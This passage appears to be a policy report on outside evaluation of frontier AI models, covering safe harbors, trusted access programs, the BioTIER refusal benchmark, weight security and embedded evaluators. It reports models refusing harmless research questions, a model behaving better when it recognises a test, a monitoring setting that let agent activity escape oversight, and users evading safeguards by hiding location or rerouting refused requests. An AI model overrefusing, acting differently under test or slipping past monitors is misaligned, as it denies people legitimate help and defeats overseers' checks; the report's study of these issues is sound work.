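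Companies can avoid much of the conflict by deciding whether to block an answer separately from whether to punish the person who asked. A filter can refuse the pathogen request whoever sends it, and researchers often want to find out whether it will. The company can then leave the account open, or restore it within a few days, if the pattern of requests looks like a test and the researcher reports what happened. That would protect the student in most cases without giving an attacker anything useful. Researchers who need the actual answers are asking for more than a safe harbor, and a company can reasonably vet them first through a trusted access program.

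### What companies have promised since

Before the proposal was published, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed this but thought it still unclear which activities the wording covered. An independent researcher with no university might not count as academic, for example, though a doctoral student probably would. OpenAI now invites people to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws", which describes a data leak better than a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

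The largest attempt at a common standard came from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programs, in which businesses pay outsiders to report flaws. On January 20, 2026, it announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a framework under which organizations authorize good-faith testing of their AI systems and offer testers legal protection (HackerOne, 2026). The framework builds on a standard the company introduced for ordinary software in 2022 (Help Net Security, *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*). CyberScoop, which spoke with HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, reported that the framework is meant to cover AI safety research as well as conventional security. It therefore addresses the main gap in the Justice Department's policy.

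The framework protects a researcher only from organizations that adopt it. The student should check whether the model's developer has adopted it and whether the developer has excluded any systems or subjects. HackerOne earns money when companies invite outsiders to test their products, so its announcement is better evidence of what the framework contains than of how much effect it will have.

Disagreements over good faith could still cause trouble. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the guidance for its general standard, tells researchers to ask about borderline conduct before they begin, and tells both sides to look to common security research practice if they disagree. This is sensible, and better for researchers than leaving the decision entirely to the company. But established practice covers how to report a software flaw much more fully than how many dangerous answers a tester may collect from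 a chatbot. A researcher planning such a test should ask the developer for written permission that names the model, the subject and the dates.

### State AI laws and researchers who use AI

States have begun to regulate the developers of the most advanced models, and these laws could affect researchers indirectly. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (disclose.io, August 2026) reviews ten measures in seven states. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten makes a researcher liable for anything, and none contains a safe harbor for authorized, good-faith security research that uses an advanced AI model.

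The review is mainly about people who use AI to test other systems. A hospital might hire a specialist to look for weaknesses in its network, and the specialist might ask a commercial model to help interpret a scan. That request may look the same as an attacker's. Most of the measures require developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks, which gives a cautious developer one more reason to refuse. An ordinary security test falls far below the legal thresholds, which in most of these measures start at more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But a filter can't determine from a request how the work will end, so disclose.io expects developers to restrict the whole subject.

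Disclose.io itself says that this prediction is only an inference. Developers were refusing such requests before most of the measures existed, and no statute requires them to. However, there is good evidence that the refusals cause harm. When Hugging Face urgently needed to analyze the July break-in by OpenAI's models, its first attempts were blocked by commercial models' safeguards, which the companies had not imposed because of any law. Its staff had to use an open-weight model on their own computers.

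Connecticut's law has the most helpful wording. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorization, or beyond the authorization given, that damages data or a system. The hospital's specialist has permission, so the developer doesn't have to count the test as an attack, though it can still refuse to help. Disclose.io wants other states to copy the definition and add a sentence saying that nothing in the law requires developers to restrict good-faith research on systems the user is allowed to test. The sentence wouldn't change anyone's legal duties, but a developer's lawyers could cite it if an auditor asked why the model answers questions about such research.

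NIST's January 2025 draft guidance on the misuse of AI models recommends that developers offer a safe harbor to outside safety researchers who act in good faith, but the guidance is voluntary, and NIST had not published a final version by late August. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would prevent states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. The bill has no provision for security research, so if it passed in its present form, it could remove Connecticut's definition without replacing it.

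## Getting a model with its safeguards off

A safe harbor protects researchers who test the public version of a model, but it doesn't give them a version with the safeguards removed. For a closed model, only the developer can provide one. Developers provide these versions to contracted evaluators, usually in the weeks before a release, and to vetted customers through trusted access programs.

A contracted evaluator such as SecureBio wants to know how much harm a model could do, so it needs the model's answers to the most dangerous questions. Trusted access programs are for people like vaccine researchers, whose ordinary work sets off the filters. These programs loosen the safeguards only enough for that work, so an evaluator without a contract usually can't get the answers they need by joining one.

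### What an evaluator can ask for

A company can truthfully say it gave outsiders access to a model even if that access was very limited. Charnock and colleagues propose a common vocabulary for describing what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read the model's answers, and sometimes its reasoning. Access to a safeguards-off variant still counts as black-box, because the evaluator sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access, the kind interpretability researchers want most, gives full access to the internals.

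Grey-box access can make a test much more precise. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If the developer also shares the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, the evaluator can estimate the rate of a short dangerous answer without having to observe one.

A developer can share information about the training data, how it deploys the model, its own test results and its safeguards. For each of these, Charnock and colleagues distinguish minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. Minimal disclosure of internal tests may be just a yes or no. For example, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Comprehensive disclosure would include full reports and red-teaming transcripts.

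Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels:

| Level | What evaluators can do | What they learn | Time | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query safeguards-off variants, read the model's reasoning, switch classifiers on and off | System prompt, topics left out of training, how well the filters perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
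| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model, see word probabilities and classifier responses | Also tool settings and detailed internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internals | Also the contents of datasets, full internal reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or a release that depends on the result |

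A company can set access, testing time and documentation at different levels. It can partly make up for a short test by giving deeper access, since word probabilities let an evaluator reach a firm result with fewer samples. Extra documents help less because evaluators don't have time to read them, and they can't find some faults from documents anyway. A backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a particular input sets off, is very hard to detect from the outside, even for someone who has seen all the training data.

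Deeper access has risks beyond the leaks and misuse described earlier. Evaluators can use word probabilities to work out a model's size and design, which are trade secrets, and an evaluator who works for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Besides controlled interfaces and temporary accounts, developers can use confidentiality agreements, log who opened what, and appoint one employee to handle the evaluators' requests.

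Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for leading companies. OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune its models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have shown UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, along with known weaknesses. Each element is therefore feasible, but these examples come from separate projects and don't show that any evaluator has received every element at once. Companies have not always reached even AL1, as the short tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show. An evaluator negotiating a contract should therefore list the items it needs instead of asking for a level.

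### What the EU means by "appropriate" access

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission also draws on the Code when judging how other companies comply with the AI Act, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*.

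The Code doesn't say exactly what "appropriate" means. A company can meet the standard with best practice, with the state of the art or with something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They also find some firmer terms in the Code:

- Evaluators should get at least 20 business days for most serious risks and most kinds of test.
- Evaluators who monitor a model after its release should get the version with the fewest safeguards, and be able to read its reasoning.
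- Evaluation teams should get the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results when the risk and the method call for them.
- Evaluators should examine how well the safeguards work, including under attack.

The Code's provision on versions without safeguards applies to monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same versions before release, because the cost and security risk are much the same. Their inference is reasonable, since a fault is easier to fix before customers have the model, but a company could read the Code more narrowly. The Code is still more specific on this point than Article 92 of the AI Act.

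A month of testing has a drawback even when the company is willing, because the developer may keep changing the model during that time. The version evaluators examined can then differ from the one customers get. Evaluators can reduce this problem by reporting early and then testing the repaired version, as SecureBio did in the autumn of 2026.

### Eighteen days with GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered preliminary findings on October 30. It received updated versions on November 6, only a week before it submitted its final report on November 13. The whole evaluation took 15 business days, and the EU Code considers 20 appropriate.

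OpenAI supplied the same underlying model with different safeguards. The main problem appeared on a single benchmark made up of hazardous requests, the test on the screening of DNA orders mentioned earlier:

| Version | Biological safeguards | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers off, first version | The model's own trained refusals | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | The model's own refusals, after OpenAI's changes | 100% |
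| Production versions | Trained refusals and classifiers | 100% |
| Railfree version | None | 0% |

The model had almost stopped refusing, but someone testing the public product would not have noticed. The classifiers blocked every request in the production versions, so the tester would have seen a perfect score before and after the repair. Testing the railfree version could not have revealed the fault either, because OpenAI had removed its refusals on purpose. SecureBio found the fault because it had a version with the classifiers off and the trained refusals still on.

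An evaluator should therefore ask for each layer of safeguards separately, as well as for a version with none. Results from earlier models also help. SecureBio could tell that 2.1% was a sharp change because previous pre-release models had refused every request on this benchmark with their classifiers off.

Because of the fault, attackers who got past the classifiers would have met very little further resistance. Customers in a trusted access program might have too, because developers may disable the classifiers for vetted users.

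The 2.1% figure somewhat overstates the danger, because in some cases the model replaced the hazardous material in a request with something harmless and kept helping. SecureBio warns that a user could still apply this help to harmful material. OpenAI knew which behavior SecureBio had reported, so the 100% score on the same benchmark doesn't show that the repair covers similar requests. A new set of questions would have been a better check, but a week is a short time to write one.

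Even so, this is a good example of outside testing leading to a repair before release. The repair depended on the preliminary report. If SecureBio had saved the finding for its final report, OpenAI would have had four days before launch to change the model and no time for an outside check.

### Who can join a trusted access program

OpenAI has published more about its terms for biology than for most restricted uses. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* sets out the main conditions:

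- The program is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI.
- OpenAI considers the institution's governance, biosafety and security, and what it plans to do with the model.
- Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects.
- The model still blocks answers associated with weapons or other acute risks.
- OpenAI's usage policies still apply, and it monitors the accounts for abuse.

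An institution applies through its account representative at OpenAI. A university laboratory with a contract can do this fairly easily, but an independent researcher with an ordinary subscription has no representative.

In 2026 OpenAI added a program for defense against disease outbreaks and biological attacks, built around GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists the intended participants, including public health agencies, national laboratories, academic groups, companies and nonprofit biosecurity organizations. Participants need relevant expertise and adequate controls, and OpenAI can narrow or withdraw their access. Governments have a separate arrangement, limited to authorized users and defined projects.

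Neither program is designed for testing dangerous capabilities. The life science program still blocks the answers an evaluator would most want to see, and the biodefense plan excludes dangerous gain-of-function research from approved uses. A virologist could use GPT-Rosalind to help develop a diagnostic test, but not to test how well the model would help someone make a virus more dangerous. Such testing requires an evaluator's contract, and OpenAI says it will continue to support outside access for trusted biosecurity organizations and government AI institutes.

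After the June export restrictions ended, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a select group of US-based organizations approved by the federal government, according to Newsday. A cybersecurity evaluator therefore needed the government's approval as well as Anthropic's, and a foreign evaluator was ineligible however good its security was.

Anthropic now argues that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company would need evidence about the account and the institution behind it, and would need to keep enough data to detect misuse. Data retention could be awkward for evaluators whose prompts include private exam questions, so their contract should say who can see the stored data and when the company will delete it.

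### Evidence that safeguards block honest work

The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026) reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. This overblocking is hard to assess because the article, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, doesn't say how many requests Claude refused or whether the refusals delayed the outbreak response.

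The outbreak was presumably the one aboard the cruise ship MV Hondius in May 2026. Experts were already criticizing the CDC for doing too little about it (Stobbe, 2026, *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say*). According to NOTUS, the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the CDC, had also begun disabling its employees' access to Claude because of an unrelated dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. It is therefore unclear how the researchers were using the model. The case is a credible warning that filters can hinder work during an emergency, but weak evidence of how often they do.

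Developers know that refusals can block legitimate researchers, but trying to avoid this can lead models to answer dangerous requests. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays a report that OpenAI executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, so as not to block health researchers. Some users who asked about biological weapons reportedly received step-by-step guides.

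BioTIER, SecureBio's test of refusals, measures both mistakes. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe how 15 experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts and checked them in three rounds of review. The experts sorted the prompts into three tiers, each with its own policy on who should get an answer:

| Tier | Prompts | General public | Verified researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
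| Catastrophe Avoidance: the narrow range of knowledge with the highest risk | 249 | Refuse | Refuse, with a possible exception for specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical dual-use research: useful methods that someone could misuse | 149 | Refuse | Answer |
| Related Biology: harmless questions, some of them close to a dangerous subject | 144 | Answer | Answer |

Marshall and colleagues gave each of 52 models every prompt ten times. Three other AI models judged whether each reply contained what the user had asked for, and all three agreed about 96% of the time. Each model gets one score for refusing the 398 prompts in the two riskier tiers and another for answering the 144 harmless ones.

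DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the risky prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%, the most of any model. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, the lowest share. Most of the harmless prompts it failed to answer were close to a dangerous subject, and Marshall and colleagues had included these deliberately. The score therefore doesn't mean that the model would refuse a quarter of an ordinary biology student's questions.

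Developers can change this balance after a model is on sale. When Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro again in July, it refused 73.5% of risky prompts, up from 45.5%, with almost no loss in performance on harmless prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* cites this as evidence that a developer can make a model safer without making it less useful.

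By the autumn, overblocking had become much worse in at least one leading model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered just 37.3% of the harmless prompts on October 29, about half the lowest score in the earlier study. By November 5 it answered 56.7%, or roughly 28 more of the 144, and it still refused about 99% of the risky ones. Anthropic had evidently loosened its filters considerably without causing the model to answer many more risky prompts. But the model still refused more than 40% of the questions that SecureBio thinks anyone should be able to ask.

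This is much better evidence of obstruction than the hantavirus report, because SecureBio asked the same questions repeatedly and counted the answers. But SecureBio decides which questions are harmless, and a developer may reasonably disagree about those near the boundary. BioTIER records whether a model answered, but not whether the answer was correct or how many real projects the refusals delayed.

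BioTIER scores can also mislead anyone choosing a model for vetted researchers. The main refusal score rises when a model refuses the 149 dual-use prompts, which a verified scientist should be able to use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, reports that the developer's model refused 64.6% of the risky prompts and states that the test reflects a policy for general users. A version of the test for trusted access needs a separate score for each tier.

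Trusted access can solve the problem of refusals in the dual-use tier, where a researcher who needs answers has a good reason to apply to a program. Refusals of harmless questions should be fixed with a better filter, because nobody should have to apply for those answers.

### Scientists who hid their location and purpose

The strongest evidence for careful vetting is Anthropic's September 2026 report, which describes five cases of people using Claude for biological research that could contribute to weapons. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries. It calls them working scientists and doesn't claim they meant harm.

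In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform. It served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude, and hid their locations. Its developer had arranged for another company's model to handle requests that Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

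Another researcher, who concealed their location, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers kept this work off Anthropic's stronger models, and Anthropic estimates that the weaker ones provided limited help, much of it clerical. In a third case, a reseller's customer got Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

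The last two cases involved toxins, and the classifier mostly let the work through by design. Anthropic built it to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, but these researchers were studying new compounds that might become painkillers or poisons. One of them told Claude to describe the agents vaguely in progress reports for a national research program.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably detect an expert's intent, so it can't allow every good use of dual-use biology while blocking every bad one. The cases support this conclusion, because the requests often made sense as medical research and the worrying signs came from the institution, the hidden location or the pattern of work over many conversations.

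These cases are weaker evidence that someone was building a weapon. Outsiders can't check them without the names, and Anthropic says they don't show that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat. A scientist may also hide their location simply because Anthropic doesn't serve their country. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

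The cases show that confirming an applicant is a real scientist isn't enough. At least some of these people had genuine expertise and credible institutional affiliations, and would have passed a check of their qualifications. The company also has to establish where the work will happen, who is paying for it and what it is for. Approval should cover a particular project, and the company should keep checking whether the account is still being used for that project.

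Strict vetting at one company has limited value if attackers can go elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 risky prompts, and SecureBio estimates that the best closed models are about four months ahead of the best models with downloadable weights. A four-month delay can still be useful, particularly when a new model is the first to be good at something dangerous. But a company whose vetting turns away a legitimate evaluator loses useful information in exchange for a fairly short delay to attackers.

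### Who should check the applicants

The companies currently do most of the vetting. They have some advantages, since they can see how an approved customer uses the model and can close an account within minutes. A government office could not follow thousands of conversations as closely without monitoring far more private work than most democracies would accept.

But a company earns money from the customers it approves, and OpenAI's life science program is open only to institutions that already have a service agreement. The company also has a reason to turn away evaluators who may embarrass it. The same conflict of interest weakens a safe harbor when the developer alone judges good faith. And the company can't easily find out whether a foreign institute has a secret military program. Anthropic learned of the connection in the chikungunya case because the grant application mentioned it.

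The physician and writer Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, objects that the company acted voluntarily and that there are no legal guardrails against this kind of use. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, describe growing calls to replace voluntary consultation with official model reviews and safety standards, possibly through CAISI. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. Reviewing a model wouldn't settle who may use the less restricted version, but the same agency could help with both the review and that decision.

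A public body can check an applicant against intelligence that companies don't have. It can publish its criteria, hear appeals and answer to a legislature. The US government has not yet shown that it would do these things well. It restricted Mythos 5 without publishing criteria, then approved organizations to use it, and health department staff lost access to Claude because of a dispute over military use. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome of the June dispute a "fragile truce". An evaluator whose approval depends on relations between a company and the White House could lose it during a test.

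Tiered access is a middle course for specialized biological AI models. Yassif says that the Nuclear Threat Initiative has published a framework for it, with separate tasks for funders, developers and governments. The initiative plans to define the risk tiers next and to help build a platform that shows how such access would work. The framework doesn't cover chatbots, but its division of tasks would suit them too.

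The best arrangement would probably be for a public body to approve institutions and for companies to approve projects. The government already does something similar for laboratories that handle select agents. An approved institution could then apply to any developer without proving its identity and security again. The developer would decide whether the planned use was acceptable and watch for abuse. Allied governments could recognize one another's approvals, so that a British evaluator wouldn't be denied access to an American model for being based abroad.

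If a developer refuses to give an approved evaluator a safeguards-off variant, it should also have to give the public body its reasons. Otherwise it could accept the government's judgment of who is trustworthy and still reject the testers it likes least.

### Testing the programs themselves

Most safety tests examine the version of a model that ordinary customers use. In its October 2026 report on the EU AI Act, GovAI points out that a trusted access program can change a model's biological risks considerably, but evaluators have examined such programs less consistently. The first of the report's five priorities is for developers to evaluate these programs.

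The GPT-6.2 Astra test shows why. If OpenAI had given trusted customers the early version with its biological classifiers switched off, the model would have helped with nearly every request on one hazardous task, while tests of the public product would still have shown it refusing every one. The railfree results wouldn't have described the customers' version either, because that version would have kept its trained refusals, even if they were weak on that task.

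Evaluators should therefore test the exact version that approved users will get, with the same filters and tools. As a simple first test, a trusted access model for biologists should refuse the 249 prompts in BioTIER's highest-risk tier and answer the other 293. If it answers many of the 249, the developer has removed too much protection. If it refuses many of the 149 dual-use prompts among the rest, the program isn't giving researchers the access they applied for.

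The vetting needs testing too. NIST plans to check DNA suppliers by posing as an attacker, and a developer could similarly ask an outside organization to submit false applications. The developer could also check whether monitoring detects an approved account asking about something outside its project, since someone with a scientist's stolen login would get past any check made at the start. GovAI's second priority, a process for monitoring models after release and reporting incidents, would cover what happens next.

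An evaluation of a program should count both the applicants it wrongly accepted and those it wrongly rejected. Developers could publish how many researchers applied, how many they accepted, how long decisions took and why they turned people away. Waiting time may matter most to public health agencies, because an approval that takes two months is of little use in an outbreak.

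## Access to weights for interpretability research

A safeguards-off variant shows an evaluator what a model will write, but interpretability researchers want to know how the model arrived at its answer. For example, a model may behave well in a test because it has recognized the test, without mentioning this in its output. To check for this, researchers have to examine the model's internal computation.

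Researchers can do much interpretability work without a copy of the weights. The computer that runs the experiment needs them, but the researcher can send it instructions from elsewhere. A developer can therefore let outsiders study a closed model in detail without handing over the weights. No law prevents this, so access depends mostly on what the developer will allow.

### What a chat window can't offer

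A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. In the simplest kind of interpretability research, researchers read these activations. For example, a researcher can record them while the model processes true and false statements, then fit a formula called a probe, usually a weighted sum, w·h + b. Here h is the list of activations, and the researcher chooses w and b so that false statements score high and true ones score low. If the probe works on new statements, the activations probably carry information about truth, though the probe may be detecting something else, such as the subject of the sentences.

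A probe can detect information in a model's activations, but it can't show whether the model uses that information. To find out, researchers change the activations, for example by replacing an activation vector h with h + αv, where v is a pattern associated with some idea and α controls how strongly to add or remove it. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 connected with recognizing a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Researchers can write in a prompt that a situation is real, but doing so won't switch off whatever the model computes about being tested.

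Researchers also compute gradients, which measure how much an output would change if each number in the model changed slightly. One calculation covers all the numbers, so a red-teamer can search for weaknesses systematically instead of guessing at prompts. Fine-tuning uses gradients to adjust the weights and can show how easily a capability returns after a developer has trained it away.

All four methods can work remotely. Some developers already let customers fine-tune models over the internet, and the National Deep Inference Facility, a US academic project, lets researchers read and edit the activations of open models on its servers. Researchers need their own copy of the weights only if they want to analyze them directly, rebuild the model in ways the interface doesn't support, keep a version that the developer might retire, or work without the developer watching. A contract can partly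 meet the last two needs.

Remote research creates a security problem because activations take up so much space. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. If it has 100 layers with 16,000 activations per token in each, stored at two bytes apiece, a full record of a 10,000-token transcript fills 32 gigabytes. About 31 such records are as large as the model itself. A company that monitors large transfers to catch weight theft would struggle to distinguish theft from research, and a detailed enough record could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. It is safer to run the analysis where the model is hosted and send out only the results, such as one probe score per sentence.

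### If someone steals the weights

A developer can't recall stolen weights, and the thief can run them without classifiers and fine-tune away the model's refusals. Training a model to forget dangerous knowledge also gives little protection. Che and colleagues (2025) tested such methods on open models and found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading ones.

In 2024, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways to steal weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*. They also proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop:

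| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND thought no company could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's scale to recommend security levels for models with particular capabilities. These recommendations were targets, not ratings of a company's existing security.

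When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its security protections should defeat most attackers other than states. The claim excluded insiders with standing access to the systems that process weights, and a visiting interpretability researcher might need that kind of access. The statement is more than a year old, so anyone planning a test now would need to ask the developer which attackers its current protections are and aren't designed to stop.

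Attackers also target evaluators. In two security incidents in 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to access public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's post on confidentiality (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know about its work on an unreleased model, and that they refer to it by codename. These precautions are sensible for protecting transcripts and schedules, but a nonprofit would need much stronger defenses to protect a frontier model's weights from a determined state attacker.

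### Ways to share a model's internals

Developers have several alternatives to giving an evaluator a copy:

| Option | What researchers can do | Main risk | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Everything, on their own computers | Someone makes a more harmful version and it leaks | It isn't the closed model |
| Remote research interface | Whatever the developer builds in, such as reading activations or fine-tuning | A stolen login, or a partial reconstruction of the model | The developer chooses the tools and can watch the experiments |
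| Secure enclave | Run agreed code on a model they can't copy | A flaw in the hardware or the code | Slow and awkward for large models |
| On-site work | Potentially everything, on company machines | Visitors learn trade secrets | Staff time, vetting and travel |
| Embedded evaluators | On-site work, plus access to staff, documents and internal systems | Visitors learn even more | The company decides how much they see |

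A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. It could let an evaluator test a model without the developer revealing its weights or the evaluator revealing its private questions. In their January paper on access, Charnock and colleagues say enclaves must become more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them. Enclaves also still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

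Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that on-site work can be safer than remote access, even though it brings a stranger into the building. Remote access sends credentials over the internet to an evaluator whose network may be weak, and a thief who obtained them might be able to take the weights or plant a backdoor. On site, the developer can supply the computers, escort visitors and keep sensitive material in a locked room. American courts use a similar arrangement in patent cases, where the other side's experts read source code on a secured computer, with their access logged, and take no copies away.

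This works well against stolen logins, but visitors may still overhear conversations or learn more from employees than the company intended. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping visitors away from unrelated work and making them wait before joining a competitor. Certain senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With strong enough restrictions, a visitor could pose less of a threat to trade secrets than an employee who is free to join a rival.

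### The case against black-box audits

The best-known argument for deeper access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper and colleagues. They point out that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and may miss rare failures. When auditors do find a failure, they can't see what caused it, so they can't tell whether it is isolated or part of a wider problem. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanation may not match what it computed.

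White-box access addresses these problems in three ways. Gradients make attacks stronger, activations help an auditor trace the cause of a failure, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the model doesn't show in ordinary use. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have documents, training data, code and the developer's own test results, which they call outside-the-box access. They suggest providing model access through research interfaces and secure on-site work, and don't think auditors need their own copies of the weights.

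Later experiments support much of this. Che and colleagues, a group that included Casper, compared attacks that use only prompts with attacks that alter a model's activations or weights. The success of the attacks that altered the model predicted how well new prompt attacks would work, and usually gave a conservative estimate. An auditor who can alter the model can therefore learn something about prompt attacks that nobody has tried yet.

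*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that is closer to a real audit. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This evidence is striking but limited, since it comes from one model and four teams. The successful teams also had the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

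An auditor with access to all of a model's activations may still draw the wrong conclusion from them, because interpretability methods can also perform poorly. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers reported that a popular technique for breaking activations into understandable parts did worse than a simple probe at detecting harmful intent in prompts.

Some of the most useful findings of 2026 were made without examining a model's internals. SecureBio queried several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra and discovered that the model had almost stopped refusing one kind of hazardous request. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the systems that monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting could cause those systems to misclassify an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly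 non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know the company's infrastructure.

Casper and colleagues were right that an audit needs more access than a chat window provides, but the public record supports outside-the-box access at least as strongly as access to activations. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's controls and procedures as much as on the model. Some of the worst risks could arise while a company uses a model internally, long before outsiders get the finished version. The July break-in at Hugging Face began during internal testing, so even a perfect examination of the released model would have come too late.

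Apollo Research's remaining reason, evaluation awareness, does support looking inside the model. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, more tests of the same kind won't reveal its ordinary behavior.

### METR inside Anthropic

When outside evaluators got deeper access to models in early 2026, they mostly received information about the models rather than access to their internals. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI.

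In September, after the summer's security incidents, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR's team had started receiving this access. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

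Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the announcement. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues who work on alignment (making models act as their developers intend). The company can have details of its model architectures removed from METR's reports, so it evidently expects METR to see some.

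This standard compares METR with a group of employees and doesn't list technical permissions. METR can read activations if Anthropic's risk teams can do so with the same tools. The term "employee-like" leaves unclear whether METR can access the weights, because most employees of an AI company don't need to. Another evaluator negotiating such an arrangement should ask for each kind of access by name.

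METR published its first results from this period of high access on November 5. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR had seen a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. This suggests that evaluators can work closely with a company and still disagree with it in public. Outsiders will find the disagreement hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

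### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower but more specific. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations, each with its own task. The table also draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Transluce's announcement, and the terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

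| Evaluator | Task | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
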